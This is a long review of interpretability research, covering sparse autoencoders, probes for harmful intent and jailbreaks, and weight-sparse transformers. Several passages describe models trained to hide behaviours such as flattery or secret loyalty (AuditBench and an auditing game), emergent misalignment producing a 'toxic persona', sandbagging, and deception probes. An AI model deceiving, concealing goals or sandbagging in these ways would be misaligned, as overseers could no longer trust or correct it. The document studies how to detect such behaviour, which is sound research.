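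*Jumping Ahead* (2024) instead uses the JumpReLU, which Anthropic later built into its cross-layer transcoders. With a threshold of 1, a JumpReLU has the same false-alarm rate of 16% but returns a genuine 2 as 2. DeepMind combined it with a penalty on the number of active features. This penalty is the same for strong and weak features, so shrinking the activation of a feature that stays active does not reduce it.

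Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, applied the design to Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They released more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million features in total, though many of these probably overlap. In the models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, the SAEs cover the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer. Training them took more than a fifth of the computing power used to train OpenAI's GPT-3, and the recorded activations filled about 20 pebibytes of disk. DeepMind gave the SAEs away because few researchers outside large companies could have paid to train them. Several of the tests that later counted against SAEs used Gemma Scope.

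Lieberum and colleagues also acknowledged that researchers had no agreed way to measure SAE quality. They listed finding productive real-world uses for SAEs as an open problem.

### Detecting harmful requests

Researchers have no agreed measure of how good an SAE is, but they can test SAEs on practical tasks where success can be measured without first deciding what a feature is. If SAEs find the concepts a model really uses, they ought to help with some of these tasks. In *Negative results for sparse autoencoders on downstream tasks and deprioritising SAE research*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs helped to detect harmful intent in a user's prompt from a model's activations. Some of the prompts contained jailbreaks, which are wordings designed to get around a model's safety training. The researchers kept certain jailbreaks out of the training data and used them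 for a separate, out-of-distribution test. Attackers keep inventing new jailbreaks, so a detector that recognises only familiar ones is of limited use.

The standard method was a dense linear probe, which gives a weight to every number in the activation vector x and computes the score w·x + b. The SAE-based probes worked the same way but could use only a small set of k SAE features. With k = 1, this amounts to picking the single best feature and setting a threshold on it.

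Researchers had good reason to expect the SAE probes to generalise better. A dense probe has thousands of weights and will use any pattern that separates the training examples. If the harmful prompts happen to be longer than the harmless ones, for instance, it may partly learn to detect length and then fail on a short harmful prompt. A probe restricted to a few meaningful features, such as one that detects requests for dangerous instructions, has fewer ways to make this mistake. Researchers can also read the labels of its features and remove any that look irrelevant.

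The dense probes were nearly perfect, even on the held-out jailbreaks. No single SAE feature could fit even the training data. Probes with about 20 SAE features fitted the training data and did well on new prompts of the same kinds, but they were distinctly worse on the held-out jailbreaks, where the team had expected them to have an advantage.

To find the cause, Smith and colleagues trained new SAEs on chat data, because the original ones had learned their features mostly from ordinary text. This closed about half the gap. They also trained dense probes on the SAE's reconstruction x̂ instead of the original activations, and these too did worse on the held-out jailbreaks. A dense probe on the reconstruction has access to all the features at once, so choosing the wrong features can't explain that result. Some of the information about harmful intent must have been in the part of the activations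 that the SAE failed to reconstruct.

SAEs did help in one way, by revealing spurious patterns in the datasets that the researchers could then clean up. But the experiment is a limited test of SAEs in general, because it covers only one concept and the standard method is already nearly perfect, so SAEs could hardly do better.

### Harder conditions

A parallel study, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), addressed both limits. It collected 113 classification tasks, including deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, whether a tweet is happy, and whether a headline ran on a newspaper's front page. It then made the tasks harder in ways that should have favoured SAEs. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of the DeepMind team co-wrote the study, so it was not an independent check on DeepMind's result.

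Most experiments used Gemma 2 9B with the Gemma Scope SAEs. For each task, the researchers found the SAE features whose average activation differed most between the two classes, and trained a probe on the top 16 or 128. They compared these probes with five standard classifiers trained on the raw activations, including logistic regression (the usual form of dense linear probe) and a small neural network.

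Kantamneni and colleagues made the probes' task harder in four ways. They reduced the number of training examples from 1,024 to as few as 2, varied the share of positive examples between 5% and 95%, mislabelled up to half of the training examples, and tested the probes on data that differed from the training data.

The researchers' scoring method simulates a practitioner choosing among several tools. For each task, they trained all five standard classifiers, chose the one that did best on validation data, and measured its AUC on test data. AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They then added SAE probes to the set of classifiers and repeated the procedure. The SAE probes would have raised the practitioner's score even if they had won on only a minority of tasks, as long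 as the validation results had shown which ones.

SAE probes did not improve results on average when data were scarce or unbalanced. The procedure used for that test relies on validation labels, so it does not work when those labels are wrong too. For data with wrong labels, the researchers instead compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression, and again found no meaningful improvement. SAE probes also had no advantage when the test data differed from the training data.

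The researchers reported that SAEs had repeatedly given promising results in earlier versions of the work, but that these disappeared once they improved the methods they were comparing them with. In one case, they let the SAE probes use a feature's highest activation anywhere in the text, while the standard classifiers still used only the last token. SAE probes then won on 19.6% of datasets, up from 2.2%. The researchers next built an attention probe, which also uses the whole text. It learns one vector that sets how much each token counts and a second that scores the token. Against this probe, the SAE probes won on 8.7% of datasets.

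SAE features also exposed faults in the datasets. One feature picked out sentences wrongly labelled as correct in a grammar dataset. Others showed that in a dataset of human and AI writing, the AI texts more often ended with a full stop. The researchers could find the same faults with logistic regression once they knew how to examine it, but SAEs made the faults easier to notice.

Newer SAE designs gave no statistically significant improvement over older ones. DeepMind's earlier work had justified the gated and JumpReLU designs by their better reconstruction at a given sparsity, but here better reconstruction did not lead to better probes. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) reports that the same study found slightly worse probes with larger dictionaries and clearly better ones with SAEs that had more features active at once.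 If sparsity were what made a probe generalise, SAEs with fewer active features should have given better probes.

Tyagi and Heimersheim also studied a case that a company monitoring its own model is likely to face, where it has thousands of harmless examples and only a handful of bad ones. With 1 to 10 positive examples, the five best probes did better when the researchers used all their negative examples than when they kept the classes equal, with an average gain in AUC of 0.045 for detecting spam and 0.055 for detecting dishonesty. The harmless examples such a company already has would therefore remove part of the difficulty that SAEs were supposed to relieve.

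### Would a perfect SAE have won?

Some critics argued that even an ideal SAE might do worse than a dense probe on these tests, because its features would be the model's own concepts, which need not match the categories in a researcher's dataset. If a model has no single concept of "front-page headline", a dense probe can combine many weakly related directions into one, while a probe with 16 SAE features can combine only those 16. Using the same layer for every task makes this worse, because the model may represent a concept cleanly at some other layer.

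*SynthSAEBench* (2026) can be used to test this because its artificial activations are built from known features. These features also serve as the labels, so an ideal SAE would identify every one correctly. The best SAE design reached an F1 score of about 0.88. F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases found, and its maximum is 1. Logistic regression probes reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. Existing SAEs therefore score lower than probes even when the labels match the features an SAE should learn. However, the probes had plenty of labelled data, so the result applies less directly to tasks where such data are scarce.

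The results of *AxBench* (2025) are also hard to explain by a mismatch between the tested concepts and the SAE's features. *AxBench* tests the detection of 500 concepts taken from the published list of labels for Gemma Scope features, so every concept should have had its own feature. Four other methods still beat the SAE, including logistic regression and asking a language model. A label may misdescribe its feature, but a user of the SAE would have the same problem. Prompting and fine-tuning also beat SAEs at steering a model to mention a given concept. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes the steering result. It applies the benchmark's ratings to data from Stack Exchange forums and argues that SAEs can outperform simple baselines.

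Probes may still work better when restricted to fewer, more meaningful directions. Yoo and Skapars (2026) tested this in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, using principal components, the directions along which the training activations vary most, instead of SAE features. They trained probes to detect deception in role-playing scenarios and applied them to other kinds of deception. A language model looked at the texts with the highest and lowest values on each of 100 components, described the contrast, and rated how likely it was to carry over to new situations. Restricting a probe to the 19 best-rated components raised the AUC from 0.706 to 0.881 on false reports about insider trading, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. The test used one small model and one source of training data, but it suggests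 that the problem was SAE features, not the idea of restricting a probe.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) locates the fault more precisely in the encoder. In its main example, a model stores three features in too few dimensions, and the training data contain the first with the second and the second with the third, but never the first with the third. Given that new pair, an SAE fails to recover the features, even when the researchers train it on the right answers, and a linear probe also fails. Sparse coding succeeds because it searches for the best combination of features separately for each input, whereas an SAE estimates the combination in one step, using rules learned from the combinations in its training data. A familiar harmful request inside an unfamiliar jailbreak might be a new combination in this sense. Nobody has shown that this is why the SAE probes failed in DeepMind's test,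 and one reason for doubt is that the dense probes did not fail there.

### What DeepMind stopped and what it kept

Nanda, who leads the team, clarified that the harmful-intent experiment was only part of the reason for DeepMind's decision, though many readers had taken it as the whole reason. The team had tried several applications of SAEs without success, and other researchers had documented faults in the method, such as feature absorption, in which a general feature fails to fire where a more specific one takes over. In one of the failed applications, unlearning, team member Arthur Conmy and two other researchers tried to use SAE features to remove dangerous biological knowledge from a model, but simpler methods did better.

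DeepMind's conclusion was more moderate than the title of its report. According to *SplInterp* (Budd, Ideami and colleagues, 2025), the team argued that SAEs were not useless but would not transform interpretability, and speculated that the field had put too much effort into them. The team was judging where the next year of work would do most good. The failed tests support that judgement fairly well, because the team had looked for practical gains where it most expected them. The tests would not support the stronger claim that no form of dictionary learning can work.

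The team stopped treating better SAEs as a main research goal but kept using and publishing SAEs. Later in 2025, Callum McDougall, Conmy and colleagues released Gemma Scope 2, which includes transcoders as well as SAEs. According to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), it covers the whole Gemma 3 family, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The release was consistent with the March decision, since a team can supply a tool that others want without making it a priority to improve that tool. In December 2025 the team also set out a general policy of choosing methods by their practical use.

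DeepMind used the findings of *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) to deploy probes, the simpler method, in the versions of Gemini that the public uses. The paper describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Its starting designs included the attention probe that Kantamneni and colleagues had built as a fairer comparison for SAEs. The best probes did about as well as a separate Gemini model prompted to classify the requests, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, because they read activations that had already been computed. Passing the uncertain 8% of cases to the separate Gemini model reduced errors further.

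Anthropic, which had stayed with dictionary learning for its research, also found probes attractive for the same job. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), linear probes resisted jailbreaks about as well as classifiers made by fine-tuning a language model. A probe reading every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while running even a 4-billion-parameter model as a separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

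These deployments also show that probes in general are less reliable than the nearly perfect scores of March 2025 suggested. Kramár and colleagues found that existing probes trained on short prompts failed on very long ones, so they designed new types to fix this. Even the new probes did little to reduce the success of attackers who adapted their prompts to the defence.

### Detecting known concepts and discovering unknown ones

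Other researchers replied that DeepMind had tested SAEs on the wrong kind of task. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, distinguish acting on concepts that researchers can name in advance from discovering concepts that they can't. Detecting harmful intent, steering towards a chosen topic and removing knowledge of a chosen subject are all tasks of the first kind, and SAEs had done worse than other methods at all three. In the second kind, researchers look for an unknown concept that answers their question, as when Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes.

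An SAE computes its features from the activations, so the features can't contain information about a concept that the activations lack, and they usually lose some. With enough labelled data, a dense probe trained on the activations should therefore be better at detecting a known concept. Researchers looking for unknown concepts have no labels to train a probe on, and they can also tolerate more errors. A feature that misses a third of the relevant texts makes a poor detector, but it can still suggest a hypothesis, which researchers can then check without the SAE.

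One of the best examples came from OpenAI. Earlier researchers had found that training GPT-4o to write insecure code made it malicious on unrelated subjects, an effect they called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect by training the model on bad advice about subjects such as health and car maintenance. They then used an SAE with 2.1 million features to compare the model before and after this training. They took the 1,000 features whose activation had risen most on 44 test prompts, steered the model with each, and selected the 10 that most strongly controlled the misbehaviour. The most effective represented a "toxic persona". Turning it up made the original GPT-4o malicious, and turning it down suppressed the malice in the retrained versions.

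The SAE was not trained to look for personas, and the steering experiments confirm that the feature affects behaviour. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports related changes in four models, where features for jailbreak requests, sarcasm, manipulation and role play became more active. Wang and colleagues also trained reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, and the written reasoning of some of these models included references to taking on a "bad boy" persona. A researcher could have formed the same hypothesis from those transcripts without an SAE, but would still have needed a way to test it inside the model.

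*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) directly compared SAEs with a language model as tools for discovering differences between sets of texts. Its authors include Nanda and Lewis Smith, the first author of DeepMind's negative results. The researchers ran texts through Llama 3.3 70B, recorded which of about 61,500 labelled SAE features each text activated, and looked for features more common in one set than in another. Asking a language model to find the differences cost two to eight times as much, and the differences it found were smaller on average. In another test, the researchers hid 10 texts with odd combinations, such as Croatian with many emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The SAE recovered the combinations, while the language model found them on some runs but missed them when the texts were in a different order.

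This is good evidence that SAEs are useful for discovery, because the SAE outperformed a strong alternative. But the discoveries are about the texts, which can come from people or from any other model. The method uses Llama only to process them. It would work just as well if Llama did not compute with those features at all, so its success doesn't support the original hope that SAEs would explain how a model works.

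### The auditing game

Finding a hidden goal in a model comes much closer to that hope. Early in 2025, Anthropic ran an auditing game with the model it had trained to exploit the biases of reward models. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three found it, and the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not. The successful teams' methods included SAEs, tests of the model's behaviour and searches of its training data.

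Supporters of SAEs could cite this as a success on a realistic safety problem, published in the same month as DeepMind's announcement, but the game did not isolate the SAEs' contribution. The three successful teams also had the training data, which included documents describing the biases, so a team could have found the objective by searching the data for the right words. With only four teams and one model, it is impossible to tell how the successful teams would have done with the data but without SAEs.

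Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, several of them from Anthropic, ran a much larger comparison in *AuditBench* (2026). They trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and not to admit to it. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, ending each investigation with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour.

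| Tool given to the agent, in addition to ordinary chat | Average success |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Opening words forced on the model's answer | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same, with many openings written by a second model | 51.6% |
| Continuations of raw text, with many prompts written by a second model | 58.0% |

SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model. The most successful tools did not use the model's internals. The poor SAE results count against the discovery argument more directly than any probing result, because the agent was not told what to look for.

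It also tests only one way of using SAEs. The researchers ran 50 general-purpose prompts through each model and gave the agent lists of the most active features. A feature related to a secret loyalty may never appear in those lists if no prompt touches on the subject. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by the standards of the time. Sheshadri and colleagues found that agents sometimes ignored a useful tool or failed to turn its evidence into a hypothesis. The human teams in Anthropic's game could search for features, follow up on surprises and combine what they found with other clues.

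AuditBench shows that Anthropic's game was relatively easy. The game's hidden objective came largely from training on documents that described the behaviour, and Sheshadri and colleagues found that models trained this way were the easiest to audit. Five tools that read or alter a model's internals raised the agent's success rate on one group of these models from 40.2% to an average of 46.9%. The same tools made almost no difference on models that had learned the behaviour from example conversations.

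## OpenAI's move from autoencoders to weight-sparse transformers

OpenAI had been training sparse autoencoders for at least a year before its researchers used one to find the toxic persona in GPT-4o. In November 2025 Leo Gao, the first author of OpenAI's main autoencoder paper, and five colleagues published a different approach. They trained small language models with nearly all the weights held at zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections and a person can follow them.

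### Sixteen million features from GPT-4

In that earlier paper, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, dropped the L1 penalty and fixed the number of active features directly. Their encoder computes a reading for every feature, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero. In the notation used earlier for Anthropic's autoencoder:

f = TopK(E(x − c))

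The decoder is the same as before, but the loss is only the squared reconstruction error. If k is 2 and the readings are 5, 3, 1 and 0.5, the features become 5, 3, 0 and 0. No penalty pulls the 5 down, so these autoencoders avoid the shrinkage that DeepMind was also trying to remove. The drawback is that every token gets exactly k features, however much there is to describe.

The team also reduced the number of dead features, which in its tests could make up 90% of a large autoencoder without countermeasures. It initially set each feature's encoder weights equal to its decoder direction, and added a second loss term that trained dead features to reconstruct what the live ones missed. In the largest autoencoder, only 7% of the 16 million features were dead, which left about 15 million working features, compared with 12 million in the Anthropic dictionary that was twice the size.

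The 16-million-feature autoencoder read the residual stream of GPT-4, then OpenAI's flagship model, five-sixths of the way through the network. The team trained it on 40 billion tokens. By training many autoencoders of different sizes, it also fitted a formula for the error that remains with n features, k of them active:

L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

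L is the share of variance in the activations that the autoencoder fails to explain. For k = 32 and 16 million features, the first term is about 0.10 and the second about 0.20. Doubling the number of features reduces the first term by about 11% and leaves the second unchanged. If the formula holds at larger sizes, no autoencoder with 32 active features would explain more than about four-fifths of the variance. The team suggested that part of the activations might be unstructured noise, in which case the unexplained fifth would matter less. The team also found that larger language models needed larger autoencoders to reach the same error.

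These results were good for the time, and the team's measures of feature quality generally improved with size too. But many of the GPT-4 features still fired on seemingly unrelated things, and running GPT-4 on the autoencoder's reconstruction raised its loss to that of a model trained with a tenth of the compute. Gao and colleagues thought better techniques and greater scale might fix the first problem. They also warned that features can look easier to interpret than they are. An earlier OpenAI project had found a feature that fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "fires on the word *stop*" scored well in that project's automatic test because the test gave too little weight to other uses of "stop", where the feature didn't fire.

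### Connections between features

By late 2025 Gao's main complaint about dictionaries concerned the computation between features more than the features themselves. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) argued in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* that circuits built from learned features look simple because they hide complicated steps that nobody has fully understood. Such a circuit may partly reflect the researchers' choice of dictionary. One earlier attempt to build circuits from SAE features needed thousands of features and hundreds of thousands of connections to explain a behaviour. Anthropic's attribution graphs were much cleaner, but each covered only one prompt and did not explain attention.

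Superposition makes the connections between features messy even when the features themselves are good. The strength of a connection depends on the dot product of the direction the earlier feature writes into the residual stream and the direction the later feature reads from it. Because superposition makes these directions overlap, almost every feature has some connection to almost every later one, even when the two are unrelated.

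Anthropic's researchers call the useless or harmful connections interference weights. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) explains that two features that never occur together can have a large weight between them, which makes the connection appear to have a role it doesn't have. Anthropic had found many connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku that went unused across millions of tokens because the features they linked never occurred together.

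Gao did not expect bigger transcoders to solve the problem, according to a listener's notes on one of his talks, published under the paper's title, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. His reasons were that allowing more features to be active at once weakens the bottleneck that makes them readable, and that adding more features splits sensible ones into fragments. The notes also record the intuition that most things in the world are related to only a few others, so the links between a model's concepts should be sparse too.

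Gao calls this property circuit sparsity. In a post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, he distinguishes it from activation sparsity, which only means that each feature is rarely active. Holding most weights at zero guarantees circuit sparsity if the features are the neurons and the individual numbers in the residual stream, because a connection between two of them is a single weight. It also rules out interference weights. He also describes in the post having to train a new model as a downside of the method, but accepts it because the circuits are so clean. Unlike Anthropic with SoLU, he was not mainly looking for a better way to build commercial models.

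### Training with most weights at zero

The models resemble GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and most have eight layers. The residual stream consists of 2,048 numbers, each called a channel. The team trained the models only on Python code generated with versions of GPT-4, some of it deliberately simple and repetitive. Sparsity applies to every weight matrix, the offsets, and the token embeddings (the vectors that represent each token when it enters the model). In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero.

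At each training step, the optimizer updates all the weights. The team then keeps the largest weights in each matrix, ignoring their signs, and sets the others to zero. For example, if a matrix is allowed two nonzero weights and an update leaves it with 0.9, −0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the last two become zero. Zeroed weights still receive updates at the next step, so one can return if it becomes large enough to displace another. The team makes an exception for neurons that would end up with fewer than four connections, to keep them from becoming permanently inactive.

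Training is harder when a model starts with so few nonzero weights, so the models begin dense. The permitted number of nonzero weights then falls steadily over the first half of training, or the first 80% for the largest and sparsest models. The learning rate, which sets the size of the updates, rises as the weights become fewer. Without this adjustment, the gradual schedule gave no benefit. The team found a bug that made the embeddings and offsets turn sparse much more abruptly than intended, but left it in because fixing it made the models slightly worse.

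Two other choices help keep the circuits clean. The model keeps only the largest quarter of the activations at each point where it reads, processes or writes information. It also has one dense component, a table of how likely each token is to follow each other token. The table is easy to understand, and it means the sparse weights don't need to store common pairs.

This setup avoids part of the problem Anthropic ran into when it limited how many neurons could fire. OpenAI mainly limited each neuron's connections, which a neuron needs to detect several unrelated things and act on them. Activation sparsity helped up to a point, but beyond that it worsened the trade-off between performance and readability.

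### Isolating a circuit

To see whether the models were easier to understand, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. In one task, the model must decide whether a string should end in a single or a double quote. In another, it must decide whether ".add" or "+=" should follow a variable's name, which depends on whether the variable is a set or a string. The examples in a task are nearly identical apart from the detail that decides the answer.

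For each task, the team looks for the smallest part of the model that can still do it. The team treats the model as a network in which each node is a neuron, a channel inside an attention head, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one residual channel. Each edge is one nonzero weight joining two nodes. The simplest MLP circuit, a neuron that reads from one channel and writes to one, has three nodes and two edges.

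To prune the model, the team gives every node a switch. Turning the switch off fixes the node's activation at its average over the training data, so it no longer carries information about the input. The team then freezes the weights and trains the switches to minimise the task loss plus a penalty for each node left on. Because an on-off switch has no useful gradient, the team substitutes the gradient of a smooth curve. The goal is to find the smallest set of nodes that brings the task loss to 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86%.

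The main measure of interpretability is the geometric mean of the number of edges in the resulting circuits across the 20 tasks. The team acknowledged that this is only a proxy, since a small circuit can still be hard to understand. So they also picked three circuits that looked simple and worked through them by hand, spending about a day on each.

### How the model closes a string

The clearest of the three circuits determines which quote should close a string. It has 12 nodes and 9 edges, few enough for the researchers to draw in full. Its main parts are two neurons in the first MLP layer and two sets of channels in an attention head at layer 10.

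When the model reads a string's opening quote, the token's embedding writes to residual channels that differ for single and double quotes. Neuron 985 in the first MLP layer reads these channels and is positive for either kind of quote, so it detects that a string has opened. Neuron 460 is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one, so it indicates which type it is. Each neuron writes its output back into the residual stream, where it remains available at that token's position.

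Many tokens later, the model has to close the string. An attention head multiplies a number from the current token, the query, by a number from each earlier token, the key. A softmax turns the products into shares of attention, and the head outputs an average of a third set of numbers, the values, weighted by those shares. In this circuit, the query is a positive constant, the key comes from the quote detector and the value comes from the quote-type neuron. Suppose, for illustration, that the query is 1 and the key is 6 at the opening quote and 0 at nine other tokens. The opening quote then gets e⁶/(e⁶ + 9), or about 98%, of the attention. The head's output therefore nearly equals the value there, which is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. A positive output makes a closing double quote more likely, and a negative output makes a closing single quote more likely.

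To check whether the query is constant outside the task, the researchers fixed it at one value over all the training data. This raised the model's loss by 0.000026, compared with 0.000147 for removing the head's output. The head therefore still does most, but not quite all, of what it normally does on ordinary code when its query is fixed. Some of the circuit's nodes also respond to other things elsewhere in the data.

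The circuit's four main components have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and this task uses 9 of them. Because there are so few edges to check, the team thought it might be possible to find such a circuit by reading the weights alone, without a task in mind. This would be a large advance on attribution graphs.

### Counting brackets by taking an average

A second circuit determines whether a list should end in one closing bracket or two. The team used its explanation of this circuit to predict mistakes, a harder test than showing that a circuit can do its task.

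The embedding of an opening bracket marks its position. An attention head averages this mark over all the tokens so far and writes the result to a residual channel as a measure of nesting depth. A second head switches on only if the measure is high enough for a nested list. Because the measure is an average, it falls as the context grows, even if the number of open brackets stays the same. Suppose each opening bracket contributes 1 and the threshold is 0.15. In a context of 10 tokens, two open brackets give 0.2, above the threshold, and one gives 0.1, below it. If the nested list grows until the context has 20 tokens, two brackets also give 0.1, and the model should misclassify it as a flat list.

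The unpruned model did make this mistake on long lists. The researchers also caused the opposite error by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a flat list. Long lists caused the first error in dense models of similar ability too, which suggests that they count brackets in a similar way. This is some of the best evidence in the paper, because the researchers used the circuit to predict how the model would fail on inputs outside the task.

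The explanation is incomplete, however. It covers six channels, which have 283 edges to the rest of the network, but leaves out 59 other attention channels and neurons with another 1,217 edges. The team doubted that anyone could trace this circuit without already knowing the task. They only partly explained the third circuit, which tracks whether a variable called "current" is a set or a string. One attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the code defines its type, and a later head uses the name to find that place and copy the type back.

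### Size, sparsity and capability

At any given task loss, the circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same pretraining loss. Some of this difference is unsurprising, because circuit size is measured by counting nonzero weights, and almost all of a dense model's weights are nonzero. A sparse model could have needed many more nodes to make up for its missing connections, but on these tasks any extra nodes evidently did not add enough weights to cancel the reduction.

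The team also removed only the circuit, leaving the rest of the model running, and performance on the task collapsed. In a follow-up, jacob_drori replicated the main results but presented evidence that the pruned circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful, meaning that they don't match the model's true computations.

In a model of fixed total size, setting more weights to zero makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Increasing the total number of weights while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves the model's predictions of code and also makes its circuits smaller. One reason is that the larger model has more places to put each connection and fewer connections per neuron. Longer training also improved the models' predictions, but it generally made their circuits larger.

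If this trend continued, bigger models could be both more capable and easier to interpret, but the team had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Even below that size, complex tasks often involved concepts spread over several nodes that also had other functions, though much less so than in dense models. The team thought wider models might resolve this, since a typical SAE has millions of hidden units and its sparse models had thousands.

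### A hundred to a thousand times the compute

A weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as a dense model of similar ability. Most of its weights are zero, but graphics chips can't easily skip zeros scattered at random, because they get most of their speed from units that multiply solid blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100 chip, these units perform about 989 trillion operations per second, while the rest of the chip performs about 60 trillion. If one weight in a thousand is nonzero, a model with 10 million nonzero weights has 10 billion weights in all, and with the standard method the chip processes all of them.

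Special software can skip some of the zeros, but Gao and colleagues could not yet use it in training, because the optimizer has to keep track of the zeroed weights in case they become nonzero again. They saw plenty of room for improvement but did not think it would close the gap, since even a chip designed for sparse models would need space for wiring arbitrary connections. They concluded that it would be infeasible to use this method to train interpretable frontier models from scratch or to fully interpret existing ones.

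Instead, Gao wanted to build one moderately capable model that people could understand completely. Posting on the forum LessWrong as leogao (2025), he gave GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as an example of that level of capability. If large and small models share circuit patterns, researchers would learn from such a model what to look for in the most capable ones. OpenAI's announcement, *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), calls the work "a very ambitious bet" and names two ways to reduce the compute needed: extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models, and finding more efficient ways to train for interpretability.

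The plan depends on sparse and dense models working in similar ways, and the direct evidence for this is thin. According to the notes on Gao's talk, the losses of a sparse and a dense model on individual tokens have a correlation of 0.93, compared with 0.94 for two dense models trained from different random starting points. This shows that the same tokens are difficult for both models, but it is weak evidence that they work in similar ways, because some tokens are hard for any model to predict. The shared weakness in bracket counting is stronger evidence, but it comes from a single task.

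### Bridges to dense models

The team also tried to connect sparse models to dense ones. It trained a sparse model alongside an already trained dense one, with a bridge between them before every attention and MLP layer. Each bridge has an encoder that turns the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder that turns them back. The bridge is in effect a sparse autoencoder whose hidden units are the residual channels of a working sparse model. Unlike the units of an ordinary dictionary, these come with weights that show how each affects the next layer.

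Besides the usual loss for predicting text, training uses three kinds of bridge loss. One rewards accurate translation in both directions. The other two use hybrid models, which run the early layers of one model and the later layers of the other, switching at a single bridge. These losses penalise any difference between the hybrids' predictions and those of the original dense model. A faithful pair should work with any mixture of sparse and dense layers, but the number of mixtures doubles with every layer, so the team tested only those with one switch.

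The researchers ran the experiments on a four-layer dense model. They chose a channel in the sparse model that recorded the type of quote, calculated how it would change if a double quote became a single one, and sent that change across the bridge. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. They also changed a channel that recorded whether a line of code should end in a colon. This had the predicted effect on the dense model, but the effect was weaker.

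Both results show that a concept found in the sparse model can pick out a direction that matters in the dense one, but a good SAE feature can do the same. The experiments don't establish that the dense model uses the same circuit, which the bridges would have to show to justify the compute they require. For large models, the team suggested training a bridged sparse model on a narrow but important range of text, such as text involving deception or refusals, because covering everything would take too much compute.

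### Explaining single weights

The circuits describe what a weight does for one task, but the weight may do something else on other text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether a single weight has one role across all of a model's training text. They sampled nonzero weights from the MLP layers of four models, set each to zero in turn, and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model read those passages and wrote up to 100 candidate rules for when the weight matters, each as short Python code. For one weight in OpenAI's sparse model, the best rule was that the current word is "import" or "from".

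To score a rule, the researchers first remove the weight everywhere except where the rule applies, then remove it only where the rule applies. Suppose the model's loss is 2.000 with the weight and 2.010 without it. If restoring the weight only where the rule applies lowers the loss to 2.002, the rule accounts for 80% of the effect. If restoring it everywhere else lowers the loss to 2.009, those places account for 10%. The score is the smaller of 80% and 100% − 10%, which is 80%. The pass mark is 75%. A rule also fails if it applies to more than half of all tokens, which prevents a rule like "always" from passing.

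| Model | Share of weights at zero | Nonzero weights passing on one new sample of text | Passing reliably over ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model, trained on code | about 99% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model, trained on simple stories | about 98% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense model, trained on the same stories | none | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model | none | 5.0% | 0.4% |

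The best comparison is between the two story models, because they have the same architecture and training text but differ in sparsity. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, the version of the study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, reports 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones in its abstract. These figures match the easier test. The stricter test lowers all the figures but widens the gap between sparse and dense models. Much of the dense models' apparent success had depended on the text the researchers happened to use.

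Still, 85% of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's model fail the stricter test. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim conclude that most parameters in the sparse models have an explanation, but they include the zeros, which need none. Their figures may be too low because the rules mostly looked at one or two neighbouring tokens and could not refer to meaning. The choice of language model also changed the pass rates by up to 30 percentage points, though it never changed the order of the four models. Rules that pass describe only when a weight matters, not what it contributes to the computation.

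### Cheaper ways to get sparse parts

Other researchers have tried to get similar benefits without OpenAI's training costs. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) start with a finished dense model and approximate a weight matrix W as the product of two sparse matrices, A and B. This creates a set of intermediate units, each of which reads from a few inputs, given by a column of A, and writes to a few outputs, given by a row of B. The researchers choose the nonzero entries to keep hAB close to hW on typical activations h, then prune units to find circuits, much as OpenAI prunes nodes.

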